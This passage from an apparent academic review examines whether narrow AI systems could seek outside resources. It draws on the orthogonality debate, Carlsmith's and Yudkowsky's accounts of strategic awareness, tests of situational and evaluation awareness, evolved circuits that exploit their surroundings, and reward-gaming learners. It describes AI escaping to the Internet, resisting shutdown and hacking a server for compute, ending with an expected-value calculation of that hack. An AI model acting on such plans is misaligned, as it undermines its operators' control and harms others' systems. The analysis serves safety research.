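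How much the concession matters depends on how many systems have a wide action space. In 2018 the author wrote that every AI so far used an algorithm we had designed, going through a search space we had defined. This is still formally true of a language model at a computer terminal, since its designers fixed the set of symbols it can produce. But those symbols can form any command the terminal accepts, so designers can now define the search space without knowing what is in it.

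The essay ends with doubt that the most general search space, the one in which human intelligence operates, could exist. It would have to be infinite in so many dimensions that the author cannot see how anyone could manage it. The doubt may be justified, but a system can acquire a resource without the most general space, as long as its search space includes a way to get that resource.

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) address the same gap in terms of agency. They observe that people who worry about AI commonly assume it will be both very intelligent and a general agent, meaning one that can act in many different contexts. According to their subtitle, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, cannot become such an agent. Mastering three board games instead of one makes it somewhat broader, but all of its actions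 are still moves in a game.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn the point about chess into an objection to a larger argument, which holds that AI could lead to human extinction. They reconstruct it from two premises:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.)

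They accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. The premise about control concerns a greater degree of the broad, general intelligence that humans have. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal without questioning the goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

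Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by taking "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence in both premises. Systems such as AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person, already have superhuman instrumental intelligence of a kind, yet they threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about the limits of its own workings, so Müller and Cannon ask how it could step outside that "frame". In Omohundro's story, the chess computer becomes dangerous because it considers more than the game, and they regard moving between narrower and wider frames as a mark of general intelligence. When online critics suggested that instrumental intelligence would be dangerous enough, Müller answered that the point at issue is whether it could lead to the escalation Omohundro describes.

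Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays roughly the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon say that calling both problem-solvers misses what sets the general apart.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do at least as much.

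Their sharpest example is an imaginary system called AlphaGo+++. Under the usual argument, this system can think that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. But it cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary, and ask why a system that can realise what is relevant to its task could not also realise that its goals are open to question.

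They do not conclude that AI is safe. They allow that there may be a continuum between the two kinds of intelligence and that some design might fall in the middle, but they do not explore this possibility. They also think highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, denies that instrumental and general intelligence are two different kinds. He argues that all intelligence is instrumental, including reflection on goals, because he cannot find any part of it that does not serve some goal. Suppose that a system whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping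 its current goal will usually lead to more, so it keeps that goal.

Häggström points out that "allowed to think" is ambiguous when applied to AlphaGo+++. It could mean that the system can consider a proposition or that it can come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider any proposition a person can, but whether it comes to believe one depends on whether it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that cares only about Go, "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" means that killing them would make it win fewer games. If "everything else" includes the number of games won, the statement is false, and a clever agent will reject it.

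The exchange conflates the ability to widen a frame with the ability to revise a goal. Let U be the objective and A the set of actions a system can consider. To widen its frame, the system replaces A with a larger set and still chooses by U. To revise its goal, it has to replace U, and it needs some standard for choosing the replacement. If that standard is U, the wider frame gives it no general reason to replace U. AlphaGo+++ can go from considering where to play to considering whether to bribe the opponent without evaluating whether winning matters. Müller and Cannon have shown that Omohundro's account requires the wider frame, but not that a system with the wider frame would also reflect morally.

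Online critics of their paper offered AIXI as an example of an agent that is flexible about means but not about ends. AIXI is an idealised agent, too demanding to run on any real computer, that looks for reward in whatever environment it meets and never changes what it counts as reward. One reply was that AIXI is no counterexample because it cannot reason about goals at all. But that inability makes it useful here, because it shows that, at least in theory, an agent can be extremely flexible about means and completely rigid about ends. AIXI does not settle whether real systems can be built that way.

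Häggström himself states several limits of his defence. One is that an agent may abandon its goal when doing so serves that goal. In his example, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees, so the paperclip maker agrees. Because of cases like this, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. The strong version holds that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal. The weak version holds only that each such pair is compatible in some environments. A rival that punishes paperclip makers is a problem only for the strong version.

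Häggström also concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any such agent who knew them would act on them. He doubts that these contested claims are all true, but admits that his appeal to stable final goals is somewhat circular, because stable goals are part of the theory he is defending. Dung (2024) concedes less in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, arguing that people who expect morality to come with intelligence misunderstand both the claim that intelligence and goals are independent and what follows if moral knowledge does motivate action.

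*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values because intelligence evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. It therefore treats the story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips as highly unrealistic, since the story assumes an absolute separation. This may count against the strong version of orthogonality. But the argument about resources requires only that some capable systems have objectives that give little weight to other people's property and safety, which could be true even of an intelligence with many values.

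Häggström's reply therefore answers reasonably well the suggestion that a system clever enough to rob a bank would be too wise to do it, but it is much weaker when applied to the chess program. He assumes his Go player is superintelligent, and a superintelligence can, by definition, think about banks. He does not explain how a program that represents only a board would come to represent money, so he leaves unanswered both Müller and Cannon's question about frames and the Utrecht essay's point about the list of legal moves.

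## The view that the step needs certain capacities, which generality usually brings

Omohundro holds that almost any objective gives a system a reason to acquire resources, and his critics reply that a chess program cannot look beyond the board. Both can be right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a system can act on such a reason only if it has certain capacities, which a chess program lacks and a general system will usually have. He set out most of this view on Arbital, where the advice is to ask what a program can do rather than worry about whether it counts as "general" or "intelligent".

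### What a system has to understand

Arbital uses the term "advanced agent property" for an ability that creates new safety problems once a system has enough of it. Examples include modelling human minds and rewriting one's own code. The three such properties that matter most for acquiring resources are choosing actions by their consequences, planning across domains, and strategic awareness.

A system that chooses by consequences does something like this:

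choose the x in X that makes P(Y | x) as high as possible

Y is the system's goal, such as winning a game. X is the set of courses of action it can search, and P(Y | x) is the probability of Y if it takes course x. According to Arbital, a system that chooses this way will, other things being equal, use instrumental strategies such as acquiring resources, but only those within the part of X that it can effectively search. This condition is consistent with the Utrecht objection, since a chess engine also chooses by consequences but its X contains only chess moves.

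Cross-domain planning lets a system form plans whose steps belong to different fields. The system works backward from its goal to something that would cause it, then to a cause of that, and so on, even if understanding each link requires different knowledge.

Strategic awareness gives a system the facts about its own position. Arbital uses the example of an off switch to show how this combines with planning. To resist being switched off, a system has to know that it is a computer with an off switch and that it will achieve less if somebody presses it. It also has to use that knowledge in its planning, because the facts alone would not change what it does.

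Computing power takes a longer chain. Arbital imagines a program that escapes onto the Internet to get more of it. In general terms, the program has to connect at least these facts:

- It is a program that runs on hardware.
- It achieves more of its objective when it runs on more hardware.
- More hardware exists elsewhere, and a network leads to it.
- Something the program can do has an effect on that network.
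- Other agents control the hardware, and may intervene if they notice.

A program that lacks any of the first four capacities cannot form the plan, and one that lacks only the last can form it but will probably get caught. People easily overlook the second because they find it obvious that a faster computer plays better chess. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* makes it the central requirement for seeing more computing power as useful, but adds that reinforcement might produce the same behaviour without the understanding.

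### The bee, the beaver and the telephone

According to Arbital, this kind of planning "probably requires generality". The comparison with bees and beavers explains why. Unlike either animal, a person can learn about both the hive and the dam and combine the two. Yudkowsky adds in *Artificial General Intelligence* that people can drive cars and do algebra even though our ancestors faced no similar problems while the human brain was evolving.

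GreaterWrong's *general intelligence*, a copy of another Arbital entry, applies the point to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A prank call the night before a game would have left Lee tired and made AlphaGo more likely to win. AlphaGo could not have found this strategy, because it planned only among legal Go moves and could not learn about anything else. A general system with the same objective might learn that its opponent is a human, that humans play worse after a bad night, and that a ringing telephone wakes them. It would need all three facts to plan the call.

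This is an answer to Müller and Cannon's question about how a chess program could step outside its frame. It could do so by learning new domains, while a program with the same objective that cannot learn them would stay inside.

The word "probably" allows for exceptions. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* gives three ways a system could come to understand its situation. Its programmers could teach it the facts, it could be general enough to learn them unaided, or it could be so good at improving itself that it becomes general. According to Arbital, a system might also understand the big picture very roughly, for instance that programmers exist and can change it, before it understands telephones or Internet security in detail, which could give it a motive before it has the means to act on it.

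In 2016, Yudkowsky judged that no machine-learning system was near the point where such behaviour should start to appear. The entry on strategic awareness goes further, describing the algorithms of the time as nowhere near able to reason about the big picture, even if someone deliberately tried to explain it to them. That description was reasonable when the leading systems played board games, but it is much less reasonable for language models, which can take in an explanation in plain English and have already been trained on thousands of them.

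### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a similar list. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was asking which systems might eventually take power from humanity. He settled on those that meet three conditions:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
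- *Agentic planning*: it uses what it models about the world to work out plans that serve its objectives, and then acts on them.
- *Strategic awareness*: the models it plans with represent, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

Agentic planning, as Carlsmith defines it, can be very narrow. He counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero (a later program that also learns the rules of its games for itself) as agentic planners, but not a thermostat or a ball rolling downhill.

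Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is whether a system could use its models to answer "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person could. He adds a similar question about stopping humans from turning it off. AlphaGo fails because its models cover only the board, and he thinks self-driving cars fail too. A system also fails the condition if it can describe what more computing power would do for it but never uses that knowledge when it plans.

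Even a system that meets all three might not seek resources. Carlsmith describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This could be very harmful to town B, but the system is not trying to hack into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying town A. Carlsmith then supposes that the system is highly capable, strategically aware and good at planning, and points out that it could still be one that "just doesn't consider plans that involve seeking power".

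Carlsmith thinks training might produce such a system, since developers will penalise any attempt to gain power that they can see, which may also discourage the system from considering one. He is doubtful, though, because the system would have to plan using a model that includes how useful power is, yet ignore that fact every time. People seem to do something similar with murder, which most of us rarely consider as a way of getting what we want, but Carlsmith argues that we lose little by ignoring it because it would usually be a bad way of getting it. He expects people to consider murder much more often in violent and lawless settings where it is an effective way to get what they want.

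The grid example shows that neither list is enough to tell whether a system will find the plan. A system with these capacities could find it, but whether it considers plans of that kind also depends on its training and objectives.

### Applying the lists to the chess players

| | Ordinary engine | Engine with a request action | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses by consequences | Yes, among chess moves | Yes for moves; the request may be only a habit | To some extent, depending on the model and task |
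| Plans across domains | No | No | Possible, but not reliable |
| Strategic awareness | No | No | Knows many of the facts; may not plan with them |
| Advanced capability | No | No | Depends on the model |

An ordinary chess engine is an excellent planner but lacks the other capacities. Its superhuman chess does not count as advanced capability, because being unbeatable at chess brings very little power.

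The engine with a request action fails at the same points, even though it can bring in extra processors. It represents none of the five facts. The engineer who connected the signal to the server knew them, and the engine only has to learn when sending the signal tends to precede a win.

Language-model agents are the hard case. Carlsmith remarked in 2021 that training on large amounts of Internet text is a poor way to limit what a system understands about its own strategic situation. An agent trained this way can probably explain why a chess program plays better on a faster machine, but it might never draw on that knowledge when told to win a game. On Carlsmith's definition, such an agent would lack strategic awareness even though it has the relevant knowledge.

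### Can the capacities come apart?

The capacities seem to be at least partly separable. If they always arrived together, the view would be less useful, since the word "general" would describe such a system just as well.

Suppose an engineer gives the ordinary chess engine a small table that lists the price of a processor, how many more games per hundred the engine would win with it, and the command that rents one. The engine could work out whether renting is worth the money, and rent one if it is. It would have a little strategic awareness and a powerful action, but its only skills would be chess and one kind of purchase. This route, in which programmers teach the system the facts, needs no generality.

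The setup is also brittle. The engine could not answer Carlsmith's question about being turned off, and it would be stuck if the rental company changed its order form. The engineer has arguably also moved the rental service inside the sandbox by supplying it as a tool. To find a route to resources that nobody wrote down, a system has to learn about things its designers did not prepare it for, which is why generality matters to the argument.

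GreaterWrong's entry, however, distinguishes general AI from human-level AI, because a mind could work across many domains and still be worse than a person in most of them. Such a system might think of renting processors but fail to do it. It might also succeed, since renting a processor is an ordinary office task. The step itself therefore doesn't require the advanced capability Carlsmith describes, though that capability affects how much damage could follow.

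An AI system can also have broad skills without planning. Carlsmith notes that translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to need agentic planning, at least at the level of performance AI had reached in 2021. A language model asked for an excellent business plan may write one without doing any planning itself, because it may not be trying to make money or do anything else.

But planning can come from the way people put such systems together. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job with several programs. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another splits the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system pursues higher earnings even though no single program does, and it could be strategically aware as well. Developers build language-model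 agents in a similar way, by letting a program that produces text act, see the result and act again. Someone who tests only that program could miss what the whole system does.

### How usual is "usually"?

People who disagree about general intelligence often disagree about how closely related two abilities are. GreaterWrong's entry gives the example of a program that drives blue cars well but red cars terribly. Nobody could build one without adding something to hobble it, because the underlying work is the same. At the other extreme, playing noughts and crosses has nothing to do with recognising pictures of cats. Is high-level chess, engineering or writing software as closely related to understanding one's own situation as driving blue cars is to driving red ones?

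Yudkowsky leans toward thinking that different abilities share more than they appear to. He suspects that people miss the overlap because they notice the differences between a ship and a sword but not the mental work needed to make both. But he accepts that specialised methods sometimes work, and that Go turned out not to need general AI, contrary to some serious predictions. Carlsmith is warier because he thinks claims of the form "humans use ability Y for task X, so an AI that does X will need Y" have a poor record. For example, one might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, but he was unsure whether the language models that wrote code in 2021 did any. The same caution applies to the claim that acquiring resources requires generality.

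The evidence that these capacities occur together is thin. It comes mainly from humans, the only known example of general intelligence at this level. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares acknowledge in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no mature formal theory of generality exists. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a related habit, common in discussions of AI progress, of ranking all minds on a single scale of intelligence. Tests suggest it is not safe to assume, as such a scale implies, that a system that outdoes people at mathematics understands its own situation at least as well as they do.

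### What tests of language models have found

Researchers usually test for "situational awareness", which is broader than strategic awareness. It covers a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to act on that knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a simple test in which the model is told to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A model that answers in German has shown that it can apply the first of the five facts. The Situational Awareness Dataset, by Laine and colleagues, extends this approach to more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025).

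Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used some of that material in a larger comparison, *AwarenessBench*. They gave 18 language models 14,381 questions covering 15 abilities, and gave a sample of 153 to 12 engineers, 12 PhD students and 12 high-school students. On the sample, the best model and the engineers effectively tied, averaging 66.8 and 66.7 out of 100. The median model scored 57.9, below the high-school students' 62.7.

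Three of the 15 abilities bear directly on resources:

- *Stage judgement* asks whether a model can tell if it is being trained, tested or used. This was the only ability on which the median model beat the people.
- *Minimal self* asks what the model could actually do. One question is whether it would be better at persuading somebody with thoughtful messages or with its charm and beauty. Models beat random guessing here by one of the smaller margins in the study.
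- *Dynamic planning* uses puzzles in which the model has to rearrange coloured blocks. The median model did not beat the people.

The results are too uneven to fit a single scale. Only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored above 50 on all 15 abilities. The planning puzzles also cover only one small domain, so they don't test planning across domains. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and more advanced models tended to do better, so the scores probably understate what later models can do.

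Reviewers disagree about how strong the evidence is for situational awareness in AI models. *AI Awareness* (2025) reports that leading models accurately tell whether they are being tested or serving users, and calls the overall trend strongly positive. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often understood exactly what they were for. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence as conflicted. A model may recognise a published test because it has memorised the test, and may describe its own behaviour by repeating a learned formula. Models failed the situational awareness tasks in a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, which the review regards as one of the better designed.

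The worry about memorisation is serious if the question is whether models have insight into themselves, but it matters less for whether they can acquire resources. A model that has only read that language models run on processors can use the fact in a plan just as well as one that worked it out by introspection. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* summarises an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained models on a written description of a test, with no examples, and found that the models could then pass it. So what a model has only read can change what it does later. The failures that Phuong and colleagues found are more relevant, because they suggest that models may know such facts and still fail to use them, although that result too is about models from 2025 or earlier.

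*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) comes closest to placing models on a scale that includes strategic awareness. The scale has five levels: recognising oneself as an AI, telling one context from another, understanding one's training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's own future (strategic awareness), and predicting one's own behaviour. The paper puts leading models firmly at the first level and only starting on the second, but the work it cites for this is from 2024. Models may also not reach the levels in order. A model that has read a lot about how developers train language models could do well at the third level while still confusing a test with real use, which is a failure at the second.

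On this evidence, the language models of 2025 had much of the knowledge that strategic awareness requires and could do some planning. A questionnaire is a poor way to find out whether they would use that knowledge in their planning without being prompted, because that is a question about behaviour. A better test is to give an agent a narrow task, leave a route to outside resources open, and watch what it does.

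## Whether an optimiser can use outside resources without understanding them

A program has to understand its own situation to plan how to get more computing power, but selection can produce something useful without planning. Bees build good hives without understanding architecture because natural selection kept the bees that built them well. Engineers have used the same procedure, random variation followed by selection, to design circuits and programs, and some of the results depended on resources that the engineers had not meant to supply.

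### A circuit that used more than its wiring

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a well-known case, a circuit evolved on a reconfigurable chip. The chip is a grid of small logic cells, and software can change what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, configured by a string of 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. Many people thought this impossible, because the circuit had no clock or off-chip components and each cell reacts about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeat.

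The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 strings in the new generation came from parents chosen mainly for high scores, with two or three random changes each. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, but by about generation 4,100 the best one did it without visible error.

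Thompson then froze cells at fixed values to find which ones mattered. Only 32 did. Some of those had no wired path to the output, yet freezing one of them badly damaged performance. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells. The circuit also worked perfectly only over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, and it lost about 7 per cent of its score when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

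The coupling was a property of the chip Thompson had supplied, so it is a borderline case of an outside resource. It was missing only from the description of the chip as a set of logic gates.

### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell's circuits went further and used equipment elsewhere in the laboratory. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, describe his search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave, here at 25 kHz. The board joined ten transistors through a grid of programmable switches. Engineers normally set an oscillator's rhythm with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted to do without one. He scored each circuit as follows:

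score = a + k × (f_min ÷ f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over two thousandths of a second, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in that time, and k is a constant. At 60 Hz or below, the score was equal to a. Layzell had found that random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so he had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

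Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They seem to have amplified radio waves from nearby computers, using the printed tracks of the board as an aerial. Such a circuit could score well because the scoring formula did not take account of where the wave came from. For example, a signal picked up this way that varied between 20 and 25 kHz and averaged 22.5 would score 0.8 × 22.5 = 18 of the 25 units available for frequency.

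Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave them a path to earth. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell inferred from their evolved circuits' behaviour that the circuits were picking up radio signals, but they could not fully explain how the circuits worked. Even so, ten transistors almost certainly did not represent a computer across the room. The circuits still raised their score by using a signal from outside the board that they were not meant to have.

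### Two cases in software

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts of similar surprises in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They chose accounts that were surprising, so the collection shows that such things happen but not how often.

The example closest to the chess engine comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas, where students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that, like a chess engine, output only positions on a board, but these could include squares at enormous distances. It won many games by immediately playing very far away. Its opponents enlarged their internal boards to include the new square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

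In 1990, Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual world of short programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. Each program had its own simulated processor. Some evolved into parasites, which saved space by running their neighbours' copying code. Others, called hyper-parasites, captured the parasites' processors and used them to make extra copies of themselves. None of these programs had a concept of a processor. But they stayed within Ray's virtual world, whose rules let one program run another's code, so Tierra is evidence about taking resources, not about escaping a sandbox.

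### Why the search space did not contain them

Formally, Thompson's search never left its search space, because every candidate was a string of 1,800 bits. A designer would predict a score g(x) from the circuit diagram for a string x. The apparatus measured h(x, e), where e is everything else that affected the result, including temperature, the power supply and stray coupling. Selection copied the strings with the highest measured scores, regardless of how much of a score was due to e.

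Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer must specify in advance every way in which the surroundings can affect the circuit. They have some evidence that a simulation can miss such effects, since a simulation of the evolved oscillators did not oscillate even though it included all the stray capacitance they expected. But the five-in-a-row player is a reason to be cautious about assuming that software is isolated from its surroundings. The computers that played the game had limited memory, although the rules did not mention memory.

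A classical chess engine is better protected than either, because its scoring formula would not rate a legal move any higher if it happened to crash a rival program. A player that learned from its actual results against other programs would lack this protection, since the rival's forfeit would count as a win.

### Reinforcement without a reason

A system that learns from reward can also come to seek resources without understanding them. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which programmers give a system more computing power. The system then achieves its goals more often, so it repeats whatever it was doing before the change. It would end up seeking computing power without knowing that it uses any.

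The chess engine that can signal its server for more processors is a simple case. Let p be the probability that it sends the signal in a given game, W₁ its win rate when it does and W₀ its win rate when it does not. Under a basic learning rule that makes the actions before a win more likely, the average push toward signalling is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀)

With win rates of 70 and 60 per cent, the push is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so on average the engine signals more and more often. The expression doesn't refer to processors. If p is exactly zero, the push is also zero, however valuable the processors would be, so the engine has to send the signal by accident before it can learn from doing so.

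In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learners pick up this kind of behaviour. Their motivating example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience to one that is easier to predict. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise the score, and "revealed" if the learner would learn to behave that way given enough training and capacity.

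In the first test by Krueger and colleagues, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, and its penalty is the sum of the squared errors. The intended answer is always 0 and 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zeros gives an average penalty of 2 per round, while always guessing just above 0.5 for the second number lowers it to about 1.25. Ordinary training, which adjusts each guess to reduce the present error, did not produce this strategy. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same scoring but added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. With large populations, the learners often used the strategy.

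The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point next round. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to count only the present reward, so they should always defect. Ordinary learners did, but population-based training again often produced cooperation. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, also produced cooperation in three of five runs, without any population. The Q-learner usually repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves tended to follow one another and to coincide with better rewards. That correlation was enough to keep it cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

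Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site in which showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users gradually leave if they dislike what they see. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. This happened only in learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so the recommender needed some skill to exploit its influence on users, even though it did not understand that influence.

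As a remedy, they tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefited its successor. This reduced most of the bad behaviour in the two simple tests to near normal levels but did not work on the news site.

In these results, some learners exploited a side effect they did not represent, while others with the same objective and opportunity did not. Knowing that an objective would benefit from more resources is therefore not enough to predict what a learner will do, because the training method also matters.

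### Recommenders outside the toy news site

It is harder to tell whether real recommenders do this. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) treats recommendations as predictions that change the preferences they predict, and distinguishes this feedback from ordinary bias, which can appear even when preferences stay fixed. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a platform that maximises engagement and users whose opinions move with what they consume. It proves that users who notice the effect can prevent or limit it by consuming less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) studies the same defence on platforms that also draw on users' social networks, and cites surveys in which people already choose strategically what to engage with.

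A shift in users' tastes does not by itself show that a recommender has learned to cause shifts, because anything people read may change their tastes. Krueger and colleagues could test whether it had learned this because they ran the same simulated site with and without population-based training. They had built the shifts into the simulation, so their experiment shows that a training method can increase them, but not that any particular platform's training method has done so.

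### How far blind search can reach

The evolved radio was probably a short step from a circuit that already worked a little. Bird told reporters that a single mutation had probably let the circuits pick up radio frequencies, according to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002). Lehman and colleagues describe an equally short step in a project that evolved repairs for faulty software, where programs were scored on how closely their output matched stored answer files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and the other candidates.

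Blind search takes much longer to find a route with many steps if only the last step is rewarded. Suppose a result requires k steps in the right order, and the search gets each one right with probability p. If only the last step is rewarded, an attempt succeeds with probability pᵏ, so the search needs 1/pᵏ attempts on average. If every step is rewarded and the search keeps each correct step, it needs about k/p. The table uses p = 1/1,000 and five seconds per attempt, the time each of Thompson's evaluations took.

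| Steps | Attempts if only the last step pays | Time | Attempts if every step pays | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 83 minutes | 1,000 | 83 minutes |
| 2 | 1 million | 58 days | 2,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | 1 billion | 158 years | 3,000 | 4.2 hours |
| 5 | 1,000 trillion | 158 million years | 5,000 | 6.9 hours |

Thompson's earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. His successful experiment rewarded small improvements and needed about 250,000 evaluations, out of roughly 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

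Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, found the same pattern in self-copying programs. Complex logic functions evolved from simpler ones, provided selection also favoured the simpler ones, and the first program to perform a complex function differed from its parent by only one or two mutations. Lehman and colleagues report that in two cases a mutation on the way to the hardest function halved the program's fitness. The pᵏ calculation therefore underestimates the chance of success when a search can survive a setback or reach its goal by several routes, but neither helps much if a plan requires a long series of unrewarded steps.

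Omohundro's chess robot would need such a plan to rob a bank. Even renting a server honestly means opening an account, arranging payment, placing an order, installing the program and directing it to use the new machine, and none of these steps helps the robot win games until all five are done. A system that knows how renting works has much better odds. If it gets each step right with probability 0.9, it succeeds 59 per cent of the time.

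Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result. They consider agents that can achieve many different goals, each made up of as many as n subgoals in order, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. From such an agent's choices, one can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

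√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.25 at ten subgoals and 0.07 at a hundred. So an agent that is competent over long sequences of subgoals must contain an accurate predictive model, even if no one built one in. The paper also shows that no useful model can be recovered from an agent that is only good at goals it can reach with its next action.

This fits the contrast between the evolved radio and the bank robbery, with some qualifications. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the second condition. It covers only agents that are competent at many goals, so it does not rule out a system that has one long routine and no model, for instance because somebody rewarded it at every step. "Model" here means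 information one can extract from the agent's behaviour. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is so ambiguous that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. An agent could satisfy the theorem without holding anything like the thought "I run on a server".

### What remains of "impossible by definition"

According to the Utrecht essay, a program cannot, by definition, pursue its goal outside the search space its designers chose. But a search space only limits which outputs the program can select, not what those outputs do once they reach a physical machine or what raises the program's score. The five-in-a-row player selected only board positions, and it won because other people's computers ran out of memory.

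The objection still holds for the ordinary chess engine. Whether it holds for another system depends on what that system's outputs affect, whether those effects change its score, and how many unrewarded steps it must take to reach the resource. The engine with a request action needs only one step, and the extra wins reinforce that step. Without any understanding, it could learn to take every free processor on the server, but it would have almost no chance of learning to get money from a bank, because that takes many unrewarded steps.

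## When acquiring resources is worth it for the system

A system that can reach resources outside its sandbox may still score better by leaving them alone. Extra options never lower the best score available to it, but the process of acquiring resources can reduce its score by more than the resources add, even if it would do better with more processors.

### A chess game and a hard proof

Suppose an agent with a computer terminal has one game of chess to play. It has a 0.90 probability of winning on its present hardware and would have a 0.93 probability with more processors. It can try to get them by breaking into a neighbouring server, with a 0.80 probability of success. If the attempt fails, the operators notice and the agent forfeits the game.

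An agent wins with probability 0.80 × 0.93 = 0.744 if it makes the attempt and 0.90 if it just plays, so an agent that cares only about winning leaves the server alone.

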